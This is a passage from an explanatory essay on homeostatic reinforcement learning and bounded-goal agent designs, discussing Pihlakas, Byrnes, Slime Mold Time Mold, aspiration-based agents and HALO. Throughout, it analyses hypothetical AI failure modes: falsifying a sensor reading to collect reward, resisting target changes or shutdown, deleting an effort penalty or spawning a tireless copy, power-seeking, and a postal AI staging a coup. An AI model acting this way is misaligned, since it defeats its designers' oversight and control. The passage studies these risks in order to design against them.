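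Warming up in advance creates a deviation where there was none, but it can reduce the total drive. Suppose the ethanol cools the rat by 2 units. A rat that does nothing goes from a drive of 0 to a drive of 4. A rat that first warms itself by 1 unit has a drive of 1 before the ethanol takes effect and 1 afterwards, so its drives add up to 2. The simulated agent learned to warm itself in advance for the same reason. In *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025), simulated agents that minimised their deviations and the effort of moving also started to plan ahead when resources were sparse.

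Digestion raises another problem, because the brain responds to a meal long before the meal reaches the blood. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain calculates the reward from an estimate of the meal's effect, based on taste and smell, while the need changes according to the actual effect. They support this with an experiment by McFarland in which thirsty animals could peck a key for water. One group got the water in the mouth and learned to peck. A second group got it through a tube into the stomach and never learned. Learning therefore depended on taste, since the water was just as good for both groups. When other animals got water by both routes in different proportions, they stopped drinking after the same total amount, so satiation depended on the water itself.

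Evidence from the brain broadly fits the theory. Dopamine neurons fire a burst when a reward is better than expected, and do so as soon as food arrives. The hormone ghrelin, which signals hunger, increases dopamine activity, while leptin and insulin reduce it. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) describes more direct evidence from mice, in which a pathway carries information about fluid balance to the dopamine system. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the theory to dopamine responses that depend on both the need for salt and its taste.

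A reviewer objected that the background level of dopamine rises during a meal and stays high for a while, when the theory implies it should fall with every bite. Keramati and Gutkin answered that their theory covers only the short bursts of dopamine. The theory therefore leaves much of what dopamine does during a meal unexplained.

### Eating without a deficit

The journal first rejected the paper. One of the editors' objections was that people get fat and take drugs, and a theory that treats reward as the relief of a need does not obviously explain why anyone would eat past the set point.

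A mistaken estimate is one possible reason. Saccharin tastes like food but has no calories. Suppose an agent with a deficit of 4 takes a sip of saccharin solution that tastes like a meal worth 2. It gets a reward of 12, but its deficit is still 4, so the next sip brings 12 again. Because its state never changes, the rewards no longer telescope, and after two sips they total 24, above the ceiling of 16. Keramati and Gutkin note that their theorem holds only if the estimate is right on average. An agent that keeps comparing tastes with their later effects should eventually correct its estimate.

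They treat very palatable food differently, by adding a bonus $T$ that doesn't depend on any need:

$$r = D(H) - D(H+K) + T$$

With a bonus of 8, the three meals in the first table give rewards of 20, 12 and 4, and a fourth gives −4, so the agent stops 2 above its set point instead of at it. In general, with a squared drive, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by $T/(2K)$. In the simulations, hungry agents with ordinary food settled at their set point, while those with the palatable food settled above it and ate more in total. When both foods were available, the agents preferred the palatable one.

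The shift grows as $K$ shrinks. If the same bonus comes with meals worth 1 unit instead of 2, the agent keeps eating until it is 4 units above its setpoint. If the food has no effect on the need, each meal gives a reward of 8 and the agent never stops eating.

The bonus $T$ explains little about overeating, because its value is chosen to produce the right amount of it, but it is more useful as a warning to designers. The bonus removes the ceiling even when the food is nourishing, since an agent that burns off 2 units and eats them again breaks even on drive and gains $T$ each time. A robot with a job usually receives a reward for the job on top of any reward for looking after itself, and that extra reward works like $T$. If the cleaning robot gets enough reward for each corridor, it will clean with its battery below the set point, just as the agent eats above its set point.

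*Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes that machines keep variables such as energy, heat and strain on their parts within preferred ranges, so that success at a task can't make up for severe internal instability. To guarantee this, the designer needs a hard limit, or a rule that puts the internal variables first, in addition to a penalty for leaving the range, because a large enough task reward outweighs any finite penalty.

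### Bodies that run down

In the original theory, nothing changes inside the agent while it does nothing, so it could reach its set point once and then rest for ever. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, gave the agent a body that runs down continuously. Reward becomes the rate at which drive is falling at each moment, and the theorem still holds, with

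$$V = d + \ln(\gamma)\,J.$$

Here $V$ is the total discounted reward from now on, $d$ is the present drive and $J$ is the discounted sum of future drive. Since $\ln(\gamma)$ is negative, a larger $V$ again requires a smaller $J$. Their simulated agent had to find several resources in a closed space, and got tired from moving and from lack of sleep. It learned how its body worked as it went along, and came to value places near whatever it was short of. In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) tested a later version with two resources.

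The theorem implies that a designer could instead penalise the agent at every step for its current level of drive, because the best behaviour would be the same. But the choice does affect learning. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2021) compared several definitions of reward from earlier studies and found that the difference in drive worked best. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation* (Shan, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) does describe a design for simulated navigation agents with a penalty that grows as battery and mission time run low, but the design adds this penalty to the rewards for the task.

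The most detailed simulated animal appears in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues, 2024). It had four legs with eight joints and needed two nutrients, red and blue, which it got from coloured balls. It died if either nutrient went too far above or below its set point. Its reward was the fall in squared deviation from the set points, minus small penalties for effort and bad posture. It learned to walk and find food without being rewarded specifically for either.

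In training, red balls had contained only the red nutrient and blue balls only the blue one. The group then tested the animals with balls that all contained the same mixture, whatever their colour. When the mixture was mostly red, the animals took in far more of the red nutrient than they should have. Yoshida and colleagues think that animals short of blue went on collecting blue balls, as they had learned to do, and got mostly red from them. The drive function was still working correctly, and each of these meals could be punishing, but the animals could not learn from them because the researchers had switched learning off for the test. The averages include only animals that survived to the end, so they leave out the worst cases.

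They also tried giving one need more weight than the other. As the weight on blue rose from the same as red's to 16 times as much, the animals let red drift further from its set point. A designer who gives one need much more weight therefore also leads the agent to neglect others.

A correct reward doesn't help much if the agent lacks the information to act on it. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation* (Yoshida, 2025), an agent could rest or try one of three places for food. The right place fed it nine times out of ten, and the food moved about once every hundred steps. The agent's energy fell by 0.05 per step and rose by 0.12 with each meal. It died if its energy got 1 unit from the set point, which takes 20 steps without food. An agent that could observe only its current energy survived only when the food happened to stay in one place. With the same reward, agents that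 also observed their last action and had a memory learned to search again when the food moved, and lived much longer.

Slow needs are hard to learn about for a different reason, which is that their consequences are heavily discounted. With a discount factor of 0.99, a consequence 500 decisions away counts for less than 1 per cent of an immediate one, and a robot that makes twenty decisions a second reaches that point in 25 seconds. A motor can take much longer than that to overheat. Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026), in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, had this problem with a real four-legged robot, a Unitree Go2. They based the reward on the temperature that each motor would eventually reach if the current effort continued. This predicted temperature responds within a single stride. Their solution resembles the treatment of taste in Keramati and Gutkin's theory,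 though they don't use that theory.

With a 5-kilogram load, a robot trained in the ordinary way overheated and shut down after 19 minutes. The new one walked for 174 minutes, until its battery was empty, and its hottest motor was still 14°C below the limit. This works as long as the forecast is right. A forecast that missed a source of heat would mislead the robot as saccharin misleads a hungry animal.

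Other extensions of the theory involve more needs or more agents. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin describe a design in which a separate learner handles each need and the learners compete to choose the next action. This made learning more efficient in complex surroundings, and they also report that the approach works on real robots. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) studies two agents that can observe each other's needs or have their needs linked. Under the formula, seeing that a partner is hungry gives an agent no reason to feed it, because only the agent's own drive counts. Linking their needs gives the agent a reason, because the partner's hunger then raises the agent's own drive.

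### What the ceiling leaves out

The ceiling depends on the set point staying fixed. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin mention a proposal that people treat financial goals as set points. Someone who reaches such a goal often sets a higher one. If an agent at its set point raises the target by 4, it has a new drive of 16 to reduce. If the designer forgets to subtract that increase in drive from the agent's reward, the agent can earn another 16 each time it raises the target and then reaches it. Keramati and Gutkin regard rewards without a known set point, such as novelty and company, as an open problem for their theory.

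The ceiling also limits only the amount of reward, and not how the agent gets it. The formula rewards a change in the measured need, whatever causes the change. Metoyer's proof covers this case explicitly: an action that sets all the needs to zero earns no more than $D_0$, but it can earn all of it at once. (In Metoyer's experiments, agents with such an action rarely learned their task.)

The robot from the first section has its battery at 40 and a set point of 100, so its drive is $60^2$, or 3,600. Six charges of 10 units bring rewards of 1,100, 900, 700, 500, 300 and 100. These add up to 3,600, but with a discount factor of 0.9 they are worth about 3,097 at the start. If the robot can change the battery reading to 100 in one step, it gets the full 3,600 immediately, even though the battery's actual charge is still 40. The discounting that made the robot take the shortest route to its set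 point now favours changing the reading.

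## Agents that seek a target level instead of a maximum

The agents in the previous section had needs with set points, but they still tried to maximize their total reward. Some writers on AI safety argue that an agent's goals should have a level that counts as enough, as an organism's needs do, and that the agent should stop when it reaches that level. Critics answer that such an agent could still have reasons to continue, and that other people will build agents without a stopping point anyway.

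### Goals with target ranges

Roland Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, proposes giving an agent many goals, most of them with a target range, and penalising it for too much as well as too little. A simple reward of this kind is

$$-\sum_i w_i\,(\text{target}_i - \text{actual}_i)^2,$$

where $w_i$ is the importance of each goal. (This is a weighted version of the squared drive in homeostatic reinforcement learning.) Squaring makes one large shortfall worse than several small ones. With equal weights of 1, being 6 short in one goal costs 36, while being 1 short in each of six goals costs 6.

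Money and some other goals have no natural upper limit. Pihlakas recommends diminishing returns for these goals, so that each extra unit is worth less than the one before. For gains, *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) uses the curve $\ln(x+1)$, which flattens but never stops rising.

Suppose an agent needs 10 units of food and 10 of drink, and also collects gold coins. It can divide its day among all three, or neglect drinking to collect more gold.

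| | Balanced day | Day spent on gold |
|---|---|---|
| Food, drink, gold | 10, 10, 20 | 10, 4, 60 |
| Score by plain addition | 40 | 74 |
| Squared penalties, gold counted coin by coin | 20 | 24 |
| Squared penalties, gold counted as $\ln(x+1)$ | 3.0 | −31.9 |

The day spent on gold scores higher under plain addition. It also scores higher when thirst is penalised but the value of gold stays linear, because 40 extra coins outweigh a penalty of 36. Only the last version protects the agent, which would then need about $9 \times 10^{16}$ coins to make up for being 6 units short of drink. The agent can still make small trades, since 57 coins are enough to make up for being 1 unit short.

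But the result depends on the units. If the agent measured drink in units ten times as large, the penalty for the same thirst would be 0.36 instead of 36, and the day spent on gold would again score higher. Smith and colleagues ran into this problem in small simulated worlds. In one of them, an agent delivered bottles along a corridor and lost points for leaving a dropped bottle on the floor. They compared several ways of combining the task reward with the safety penalty, including a curve with logarithmic gains and exponential losses. When they multiplied the task reward by 100, that curve's average score during training fell only slightly, from 5.57 to 5.38. When they multiplied the safety penalty by 100 instead, its score fell to −4.33, while an older method with a fixed safety threshold scored −0.21. After training, the curve and the older method did about equally well. Smith and colleagues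 didn't include plain addition, so the experiment doesn't show how much the curves improve on it.

*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) describes eight simulated worlds for testing whether agents can pursue goals of this kind. In one, the agent loses points for overeating as well as for going hungry, so an agent that eats whenever it can does badly. Other worlds add drink, gold and silver. With logarithmic gains, 20 coins of each metal score 6.1 and 40 gold coins alone score 3.7, whereas plain addition would score them equally. In another world, food grows back more slowly as it runs low, and not at all once the agent has eaten the last of it. These worlds are tiny, but Pihlakas reports that the goals in them have been difficult to learn.

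An agent with many goals can give all its attention to one it can't reach, because that goal stays furthest from its target. This happened with grooming in the robot whose coat could never reach its target. Pihlakas says that the agent must sometimes abandon such a goal, but doesn't say how it should recognise one. Smith and colleagues describe an agent with so many goals that every action harms at least one of them. If the agent is cautious, it does nothing, and they suggest that it could then ask a person for help.

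Pihlakas also expects these agents to accept shutdown and new targets more readily than maximisers do, but the formula doesn't imply this. If an agent with a target of 100 judges the future by its present target, it will expect a penalty of 10,000 from a plan to lower the target to 0, and so has a reason to prevent the change. To avoid this, it would need a further rule that makes it judge each period by the target that applies at the time.

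### Reducing errors to zero

*The Mind in the Wheel*, a series on the blog Slime Mold Time Mold, made a similar proposal in April 2025. It describes people and other animals as minimisers, which track errors such as hunger and cold and try to reduce them to zero. Someone lying on a beach in Tahiti with a drink has few errors left to correct and is mostly happy to stay there. A reward maximiser has no such stopping point, because more reward is always better.

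Slime Mold Time Mold's main example is an AI that delivers parcels for the United States Postal Service. If the AI is rewarded for every parcel, it has an incentive to deliver as many as possible, without limit, and to use the loosest definitions of "deliver" and "parcel". If it minimises delivery time instead, it might stage a coup to stop people sending parcels, but it would become inactive once there were none left. The blog presents this as the safer design. A coup is an odd example of safety, but the blog acknowledges that minimisers can be dangerous and claims only that they stop at some point.

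They don't stop if the target is a rate of growth. An agent told to keep 100 plants in a greenhouse can reach its target and rest. An agent told to double the number of plants every week can also have an error of zero each week, but it needs 200 plants after one week and 1,600 after four. After 52 weeks it needs

$$100 \times 2^{52} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{17},$$

or nearly 900 plants for every square metre of the Earth's surface. Slime Mold Time Mold therefore warns against controlling rates of change, and still more strongly against controlling the rate at which a rate changes. This is a serious restriction in practice, because businesses often set growth targets. Revenue that grows by 20 per cent a year is about 9,100 times as large after 50 years.

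### Limited goals that need a lot of planning

In *Re SMTM*, a reply to the whole series, Steven Byrnes (2025) agrees that feedback loops such as hunger are real and important, but not that they make AI safe. He points out that maximising a quantity $X$ is the same as minimising $-X$, or $1/X$ if $X$ is positive. If the Postal Service told its AI to minimise 1 divided by the number of parcels delivered, the AI would still maximise deliveries. Keramati and Gutkin's agents did both at once, since they maximised reward by minimising drive.

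The word "minimise" doesn't capture the blog's distinction, but part of that distinction still holds. The useful difference is between targets that an agent can reach and targets that it can't. An agent that wants 100 plants can have exactly 100, but an agent that minimises one divided by the number of parcels it delivers can never reach zero.

A target can be finite and still be hard to reach. Byrnes compares managing the stock in a warehouse with earning a billion dollars or winning at chess. Too much stock and too little are both bad, and the manager can correct either with small adjustments, much as the body corrects its temperature. Earning a billion dollars and winning at chess are also finite goals, but small adjustments won't achieve them. The agent has to invent strategies, try them out and acquire things it needs only as means. Developers want AI that can do this, so they can't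 limit themselves to problems like managing stock.

AI safety researchers use the term *instrumental convergence* for the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same means, such as money, influence and their own survival. In reply to the worry that an agent seeking a target level would also gather power, the blog Slime Mold Time Mold says that people and animals don't spend every spare moment gathering resources, and that people often watch television instead.

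Byrnes answers with the example of Joe, a start-up founder who is driven by feedback in the same way as the people watching television. Joe learns that a mob boss will murder both his young children in exactly ten years. He has one limited goal, for them to live through that day. He will try to earn money for guards, befriend the police chief and local officials, and look after his own health so that he's still around in ten years. He will also avoid anything that might make him care less, including LSD and Buddhist enlightenment.

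On the blog's account, agents seek power mainly when they lack the means to correct an error. Joe's case fits this, because he lacks the means for ten years. The disagreement is therefore partly about how often agents will lack the means. A thermostat never does, but an agent with a difficult job that lasts for months could lack them most of the time.

They also explain the television differently. According to the blog, people relax because their needs are met. Byrnes thinks that most people don't seek power aggressively because they have social and moral drives that make them want to fit in. If he is right, an AI with needs like hunger but no social drives would lack most of what restrains people. Researchers could investigate this disagreement by giving otherwise identical agents different drives.

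### Making sure

Another reason for Joe never to stop is that he can always make his children a little safer. An agent with a much simpler goal also has a reason never to stop, because it can always become a little surer that it has succeeded. Suppose it gets 1 point if there are 100 paperclips in a bin and nothing otherwise. It has counted them and is 99 per cent sure there are 100, but each further check removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt.

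| Checks so far | Chance of success | Gain from the last check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | |
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.009 |
| 2 | 99.99% | 0.0009 |
| 3 | 99.999% | 0.00009 |

The tenth check adds only $9 \times 10^{-12}$, but an agent with nothing else to do will still make the check because the gain is more than zero. It could also gather resources for better checks, or build a fortress around the bin. *A Little Puzzle about Termination* (2013) starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known version of this argument. A reader of Slime Mold Time Mold applied the argument to the postal AI, which might take control of as much matter as possible so that nobody could ever send a parcel again.

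Homeostatic agents have this problem too. If an agent with a target of 100 thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the bin holds only 90, its expected squared deviation is $0.01 \times 10^2 = 1$. The ceiling on total reward limits the gain from further checks to 1 point but doesn't eliminate it.

Pihlakas answers that an agent with many goals would have better things to do, and that safety checks should also have diminishing returns. This works as long as another goal is far enough from its target. When all the goals are within range, the agent is supposed to be idle, but a tiny gain is again the best thing available. He also says that whoever ordered 100 paperclips will probably take them away, so the agent doesn't need to guard them forever. This is a good reason to define the task as delivering the paperclips, but it doesn't help with goals that last, such as keeping a patient alive.

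A small penalty for effort works better. If the agent loses 0.001 points for each check, it makes the first one and stops, because the second would gain it only 0.0009. But if better equipment reduces the penalty per check to 0.000001, the agent makes four. Designers therefore have to raise the penalty for effort whenever checks become easier.

### The lazy agent

An agent with such a cost is usefully lazy, but Byrnes argues that it might not stay that way, because it could delete the part of its program that makes effort unpleasant or start a copy of itself without that part. He compares this to a person taking Adderall, a stimulant, to get more done.

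Suppose that guarding the bin takes 500 hours and raises the chance of success from 99 to 99.99 per cent, a gain of 0.0099. If the lazy agent loses 0.001 points for each hour of effort, the penalty is 0.5, so it doesn't guard the bin itself. If it can start a tireless copy in two hours, it loses only 0.002, which is less than the gain, so it starts the copy. Counting the copy's effort as the agent's own would remove this incentive, because the penalty would then be 0.502. But the agent would also have to count the effort of contractors, machines and programs that it sets to work less directly, and it is hard to say where the counting should stop.

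When a commenter raised the same problem under his post, Pihlakas agreed that it could happen but denied that the agent could make a copy without consequences. He argued that the original agent would be responsible for whatever the copy did, and that a properly built copy would respect the original's other goals. This helps if the harm done by the copy counts as a deviation from one of those goals, but an agent whose only goals are paperclips and a full battery has no such goal. Pihlakas presents target ranges as necessary but not sufficient for safety, which puts him closer to Byrnes on this point than it first appears.

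An older version of the argument concerns *satisficers*, agents that accept any option that is good enough. Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) considers one that accepts an expected 9 paperclips, such as a 90 per cent chance of 10. A maximiser in its place would do at least as well, so the satisficer can meet its target by turning itself into one. It may well do that if rewriting itself is easier than working out a complicated plan.

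The title slightly overstates the case, because a satisficer that already expects to reach its target has no reason to prefer becoming a maximiser. A commenter gave an example of a satisficer that does have a reason. Sally, whose target is 9 paperclips, enters a game that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9 or turn them down and get 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so before the toss she expects an average of 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximiser she would hold out for the 10 and expect an average of 9, so she rewrites herself as one. Another commenter pointed out that she doesn't need to if she can choose a whole plan in advance instead of judging each offer as it comes.

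### Aiming for an average

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, designed an agent that does plan in this way and has no quantity to maximise. The user chooses some things to measure and a set of acceptable expected totals, called an *aspiration*. A shopper's aspiration might be to buy ten apples or oranges at no more than one euro each. The agent has to make the expected totals fall inside that set, and all results inside it are equally acceptable.

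Suppose an agent is meant to make an average total of 100 paperclips over two days, and can make 0, 40 or 80 a day. It first works backwards from the end to find the lowest and highest average totals it can still reach from each situation. If it makes 40 on the first day, it can reach any average total from 40 to 120, so 100 is still possible and its target for the second day is 60. No single action gives 60, so it chooses 40 or 80 with equal probability. The final total is either 80 or 120, which averages to 100.

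At every step the agent can choose an action by any rule the designer likes. If that action would miss the target, the agent balances it by giving some probability to an action that misses in the other direction. Dima and colleagues prove that the agent meets any aspiration that is possible at the start. In Sally's game, an agent with an aspiration of 9 would have a target of 10 after a winning toss and would turn down the 9 paperclips, without rewriting itself.

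The design also removes the agent's reason to keep checking whether it has succeeded. If a user asks for at least a 95 per cent probability of success, an agent at 99 per cent has already met that aspiration and gains nothing by reaching 99.9. *A Little Puzzle about Termination* objects that an agent with such a target could never be certain it had reached 95 per cent, so it would start checking that instead. The objection doesn't apply here because the agent calculates the probability from a model of the world that it takes to be correct, but this also means the guarantee fails if the model is wrong. The proof also needs a finite world in which the agent never returns to an earlier situation, though a clock reading can make each situation different from earlier ones.

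An aspiration of "at least 95 per cent" gives the agent no reason to build the fortress, but it still allows the agent to build it, because 100 per cent also meets the aspiration. An upper limit would exclude the fortress, but it could also require the agent to fail on purpose. If the aspiration is between 95 and 97 per cent and the agent's ordinary method succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the agent has to fail deliberately in about 2 per cent of cases, which might be acceptable when making paperclips but not in surgery.

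An agent can also reach the right average through extreme outcomes. If it should keep a room at an average of 20°C, it could set the temperature to 0°C or 40°C with equal probability. The user can prevent this by adding the squared deviation from 20°C as a second measurement and requiring its average to be small, which brings back the squared penalty that Pihlakas uses. Rare disasters are harder to exclude. Suppose an agent with a target of 100 paperclips can start an uncontrolled factory that makes a million. It could start the factory with a probability of 1 in 10,000, do nothing otherwise, and have exactly the right average. If it picked its first choice from 100 possible actions with equal probability, it would start the factory about once in a million tasks.

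Dima and colleagues know that the aspiration alone is not enough for safety, so they use the agent's freedom of choice to add safety rules. The agent can favour actions that resemble what people usually do, or avoid situations from which it could make the world very unpredictable. They recommend combining such rules with some randomness and not optimising any of them strictly, because a badly chosen rule could also go wrong. These rules would make the factory less likely, but the proof doesn't cover them. The team's numerical experiments measured how much computation the method needs, not how safely an agent behaves.

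The tireless copy is a similar case. Byrnes's lazy agent starts the copy because doing so benefits it slightly. An aspiration-based agent that already meets its target gains nothing, so it has no motive to start one. But if the copy would produce an acceptable average, only the extra safety rules give the agent a reason not to start it. The reply therefore refutes the claim that every agent with a reachable target is driven to extremes, but it doesn't show how often an agent that is indifferent to extremes would choose one.

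### What people will build

Byrnes's remaining objection is about developers, so better designs can't answer it. If one person builds an agent that does a reasonable amount of work and stops, someone else may build one that never stops, because it earns more. He gives the example of an AI that has designed a solar cell that is 23 per cent efficient and keeps working ruthlessly for another 0.1 per cent. He argues that this is less absurd than it may seem, because he has eaten about 40,000 meals and still wants the next one. The extra 0.1 per cent could also be worth money to a company that sells solar cells.

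Slime Mold Time Mold advises developers to avoid reward functions. Byrnes predicts that some will use them anyway, which doesn't contradict that advice. Pihlakas applies the same commercial reasoning to overly cautious agents, saying that nobody would give resources to an agent that spent them all on checking its own safety.

How much a developer gives up by building a bounded agent depends on the job. Someone who wants a building kept at 20°C loses nothing if the agent stops there, but an investor who wants as much profit as possible loses whatever the agent would have earned past its target. One commenter on Pihlakas's post thought the design suited agents of roughly human ability that don't make many copies of themselves, and wanted international treaties to keep AI near that level for a while. Under such treaties, the investor's rivals would face the same limits, so using a bounded agent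 would no longer put the investor at a disadvantage.

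## Limits on repetition modelled on opponent processes

The agents in the previous section try to reach a target amount, such as 100 paperclips in a bin. A designer can also limit how often an agent makes a paperclip, regardless of how many are in the bin. Habituation does this by making a repeated activity less attractive. A proposal called HALO goes further and treats too much repetition as harmful. It combines mathematics from pharmacology with a psychological theory of why pleasures have unpleasant after-effects.

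### A pleasure and its opposite

*An Opponent-Process Theory of Motivation* (Solomon and Corbit, 1974) describes a caged laboratory dog that suddenly gets a single sweet. It wags its tail, eats, and then stands tense and motionless, watching the experimenter's hand. If no second sweet comes, it loses interest after 15 to 30 seconds and goes back to what it was doing.

They explain this with two processes. The *a-process* is the direct response to the sweet, which starts and stops quickly. It sets off a *b-process* with the opposite feeling, which builds up and fades slowly. The dog's feeling at any moment is the difference between the two. If the a-process has a strength of 10 and the b-process has reached 4, the dog feels a pleasure of 6. When the sweet is gone, the a-process drops to 0 and the remaining 4 feels like craving.

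The theory also covers unpleasant events, with the feelings reversed. In one experiment, researchers recorded dogs' heart rates while giving them electric shocks. During the first few shocks, some dogs' heart rates rose by 150 beats a minute. When the shock stopped, the rate fell to 20 or 30 beats below normal and recovered within about a minute. After several sessions, the rise had almost disappeared, but the fall afterwards was sometimes more than 50 beats and took two to five minutes to wear off. Solomon and Corbit conclude that use strengthens the b-process and disuse weakens it, while the a-process stays much the same.

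Solomon (1980), in *The Opponent-Process Theory of Acquired Motivation*, reports a similar result for something pleasant. Ducklings repeatedly saw a moving substitute for their mother for one minute and then lost it for one minute. Their distress calls during the minutes without it gradually increased. The time between presentations matters a great deal in the theory, because a long enough gap lets the b-process fade. These measurements are better evidence than some of the theory's other examples, such as falling in love, for which Solomon and Corbit rely on "public lore".

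The b-process is an awkward model for a check on desire, because it reduces the pleasure of a repeated act but also leaves a bad feeling that another repetition would remove at once. This is why the tense dog wants another sweet. Solomon and Corbit use the same effect to explain why it's hard to stop eating peanuts and why people become addicted to drugs. An agent that acted on its current feelings could repeat an act more often because of its b-process. HALO is designed to avoid this by calculating the whole after-effect before the agent acts.

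### Once a day and once a minute

*A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem* (Henry, Pedersen and colleagues, 2024) introduced HALO, or "hormetic alignment via opponent processes". *Hormesis* is a pattern in which a small dose does good and a large dose does harm. In one of the paper's examples, an analysis of 12 studies linked drinking up to 600 millilitres of coffee a day to a lower risk of depression, and drinking more than that to a higher risk.

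In their model, each act is a dose. It adds one unit to a fast store, which loses half its contents about every 35 minutes. Whatever drains out of the fast store flows into a slow store, which takes nearly three hours to lose half. If $a$ and $b$ are the levels of the two stores, the effect on a person's mood is roughly

$$H = \frac{a^2}{1+a^2} - \frac{3b^2}{E^2+b^2}.$$

The first term is the pleasure, which can never exceed 1. The second is the opposite reaction, which can never exceed 3. $E$ is the level of the slow store at which the reaction reaches half its maximum, and is normally 9. The units of $H$ are *hedons*, positive for pleasure and negative for pain. (The full model adds some short delays.)

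The table shows the results of these settings for a person affected by a single act and for a person affected by the same act every minute.

| Time since the first act | One act | One act every minute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | +0.43 | +1.0 |
| 1 hour | +0.08 | −1.5 |
| 2 hours | −0.01 | −1.9 |
| 4 hours | −0.01 | −2.0 |
| 8 hours | 0.00 | −2.0 |
| 24 hours | 0.00 | −2.0 |

The single act is pleasant for about an hour and three quarters, then very slightly unpleasant for some hours. In total, it is worth about +13 hedon-minutes (one hedon-minute is one hedon for one minute). Its effects are gone by the next day, so a person who repeats the act once a day gains about 13 hedon-minutes each time.

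With an act every minute, the pleasure soon approaches its maximum of 1. The slow store has no time to drain, and the reaction overtakes the pleasure after about half an hour. The mood settles at $1 - 3 = -2$, so the person loses about 2,900 hedon-minutes a day.

The model is simpler than Solomon and Corbit's theory, in which the b-process grows stronger with practice. In the model, reactions add up because each act comes before the last reaction has faded, but the settings never change, so a day's rest clears the accumulated reaction. A b-process strengthened by practice would still be stronger the next day, so the safe pace might have to fall over time.

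The result also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Over the first 30 minutes, an act every minute is worth about 20 hedon-minutes and a single act only 10. Henry and colleagues note that any simulation of limited length is biased towards the act, because it cuts off part of the slower reaction. Their simulations run for 4,000 minutes by default, or nearly three days. If an agent could shorten the simulation to half an hour, it would judge almost any act worth repeating constantly.

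### The algorithm

Before the agent starts, people fill a database with simple behaviours and the settings for each, such as $E$ and the speeds at which the stores drain. The agent then repeats the following steps until it is switched off.

1. It examines its surroundings and proposes several actions.
2. For each action, it searches the database for similar behaviours. If it finds some, it bases the new action's settings on theirs, according to how close they are.
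3. If it finds nothing similar, it asks a person for the settings.
4. It simulates the action at different amounts to find the best amount (the *hormetic apex*) and the highest safe amount (the *hormetic limit*), and stores the settings in the database.
5. It chooses the action with the best combination of apex and limit, carries it out for the length of the simulation, and starts again.

Suppose a robot's database contains only paperclips and the robot proposes making binder clips. The search finds paperclips, so binder clips get similar limits. If the robot proposes repainting the office, the search should find nothing close, so the robot has to ask.

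Henry and colleagues don't define the best combination of apex and limit, so the algorithm can't choose between an action that does a lot of good but has a low limit and one that does a little good but has a high limit. The algorithm also doesn't record how much of the slow reaction remains when a new round begins, so the robot could use up its allowance of paperclips, start a new round and use it up again. In the rest of the proposal, they clearly assume that the agent takes its recent actions into account, and a record would be easy to add.

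Calling this limit "safe" is also generous, because it is the amount at which the total benefit has fallen back to zero. Every act beyond the best amount makes things worse, and at the limit these later acts have cancelled all the good that the earlier ones did. Henry and colleagues do suggest setting the limit lower at first and raising it as people come to trust the settings.

### How many paperclips?

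The worked example is an office of ten people who need about one paperclip an hour, or more exactly 0.015 a minute. The *frequency analysis* asks what happens if the agent keeps up a steady pace for ever. At a pace of $f$ paperclips a minute, the stores level off at $a = 50f$ and $b = 250f$, and the formula for $H$ then gives the long-run mood. These are the values with $E = 12.4$:

| Paperclips per minute | Pleasure | Reaction | Mood |
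|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.03 | +0.03 |
| 0.015 | 0.36 | 0.25 | +0.11 |
| 0.025 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 2.41 | −1.45 |

The best pace is 0.015 a minute, or one paperclip every 67 minutes. The limit is about 0.025, or one every 40 minutes.

The *count analysis* is for an office that sometimes needs five paperclips at once. It fixes the pace and varies the number. The agent stops after each batch, before the stores level off, so the result has to come from a simulation. With $E = 9.2$ and 50 minutes between paperclips, which is the default in the published code, the total benefit rises from about 14 hedon-minutes for one paperclip to about 38 for five, then falls back to near zero at twelve. Henry and colleagues report a best number of 5 and a limit of about 12. These figures apply only to the first batch, after which the agent is supposed to wait until the mood has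 returned to normal.

(The preprint and the journal version both give $E$ as 9.2 for the frequency analysis and 12.4 for the count analysis. The equations produce the reported limits only if these two values are the other way round. With 9.2, the frequency analysis would give a best pace of about 0.006 and a limit of about 0.009.)

The team adjusted $E$ until the best amount in each analysis matched what the office needed, so these amounts are weaker findings than they appear. If the team had believed the office needed ten paperclips an hour, they could have found a value of $E$ for that too. The limits of 0.025 and 12 follow from the equations, but they depend on the assumed shape of the curves, which nobody has measured for paperclips. The example shows that the model can express a limit people already have in mind.

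The model also understates the harm of a large excess. Since the mood can't fall below −2, a thousand paperclips a minute scores hardly worse than one a minute. A bonus of 3 for high output would outweigh even the lowest mood, so the limit has to work as a hard cap.

Some settings don't reliably cap repetition. Henry and colleagues found a few that make the act harmful at a moderate pace but beneficial again at an extremely fast one. In their example, the pleasure and the reaction have the same maximum strength, so the reaction can't clearly outweigh the pleasure once both are near that maximum. They warn that such settings could bring back the runaway paperclip maker, and recommend avoiding them.

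### The journal version

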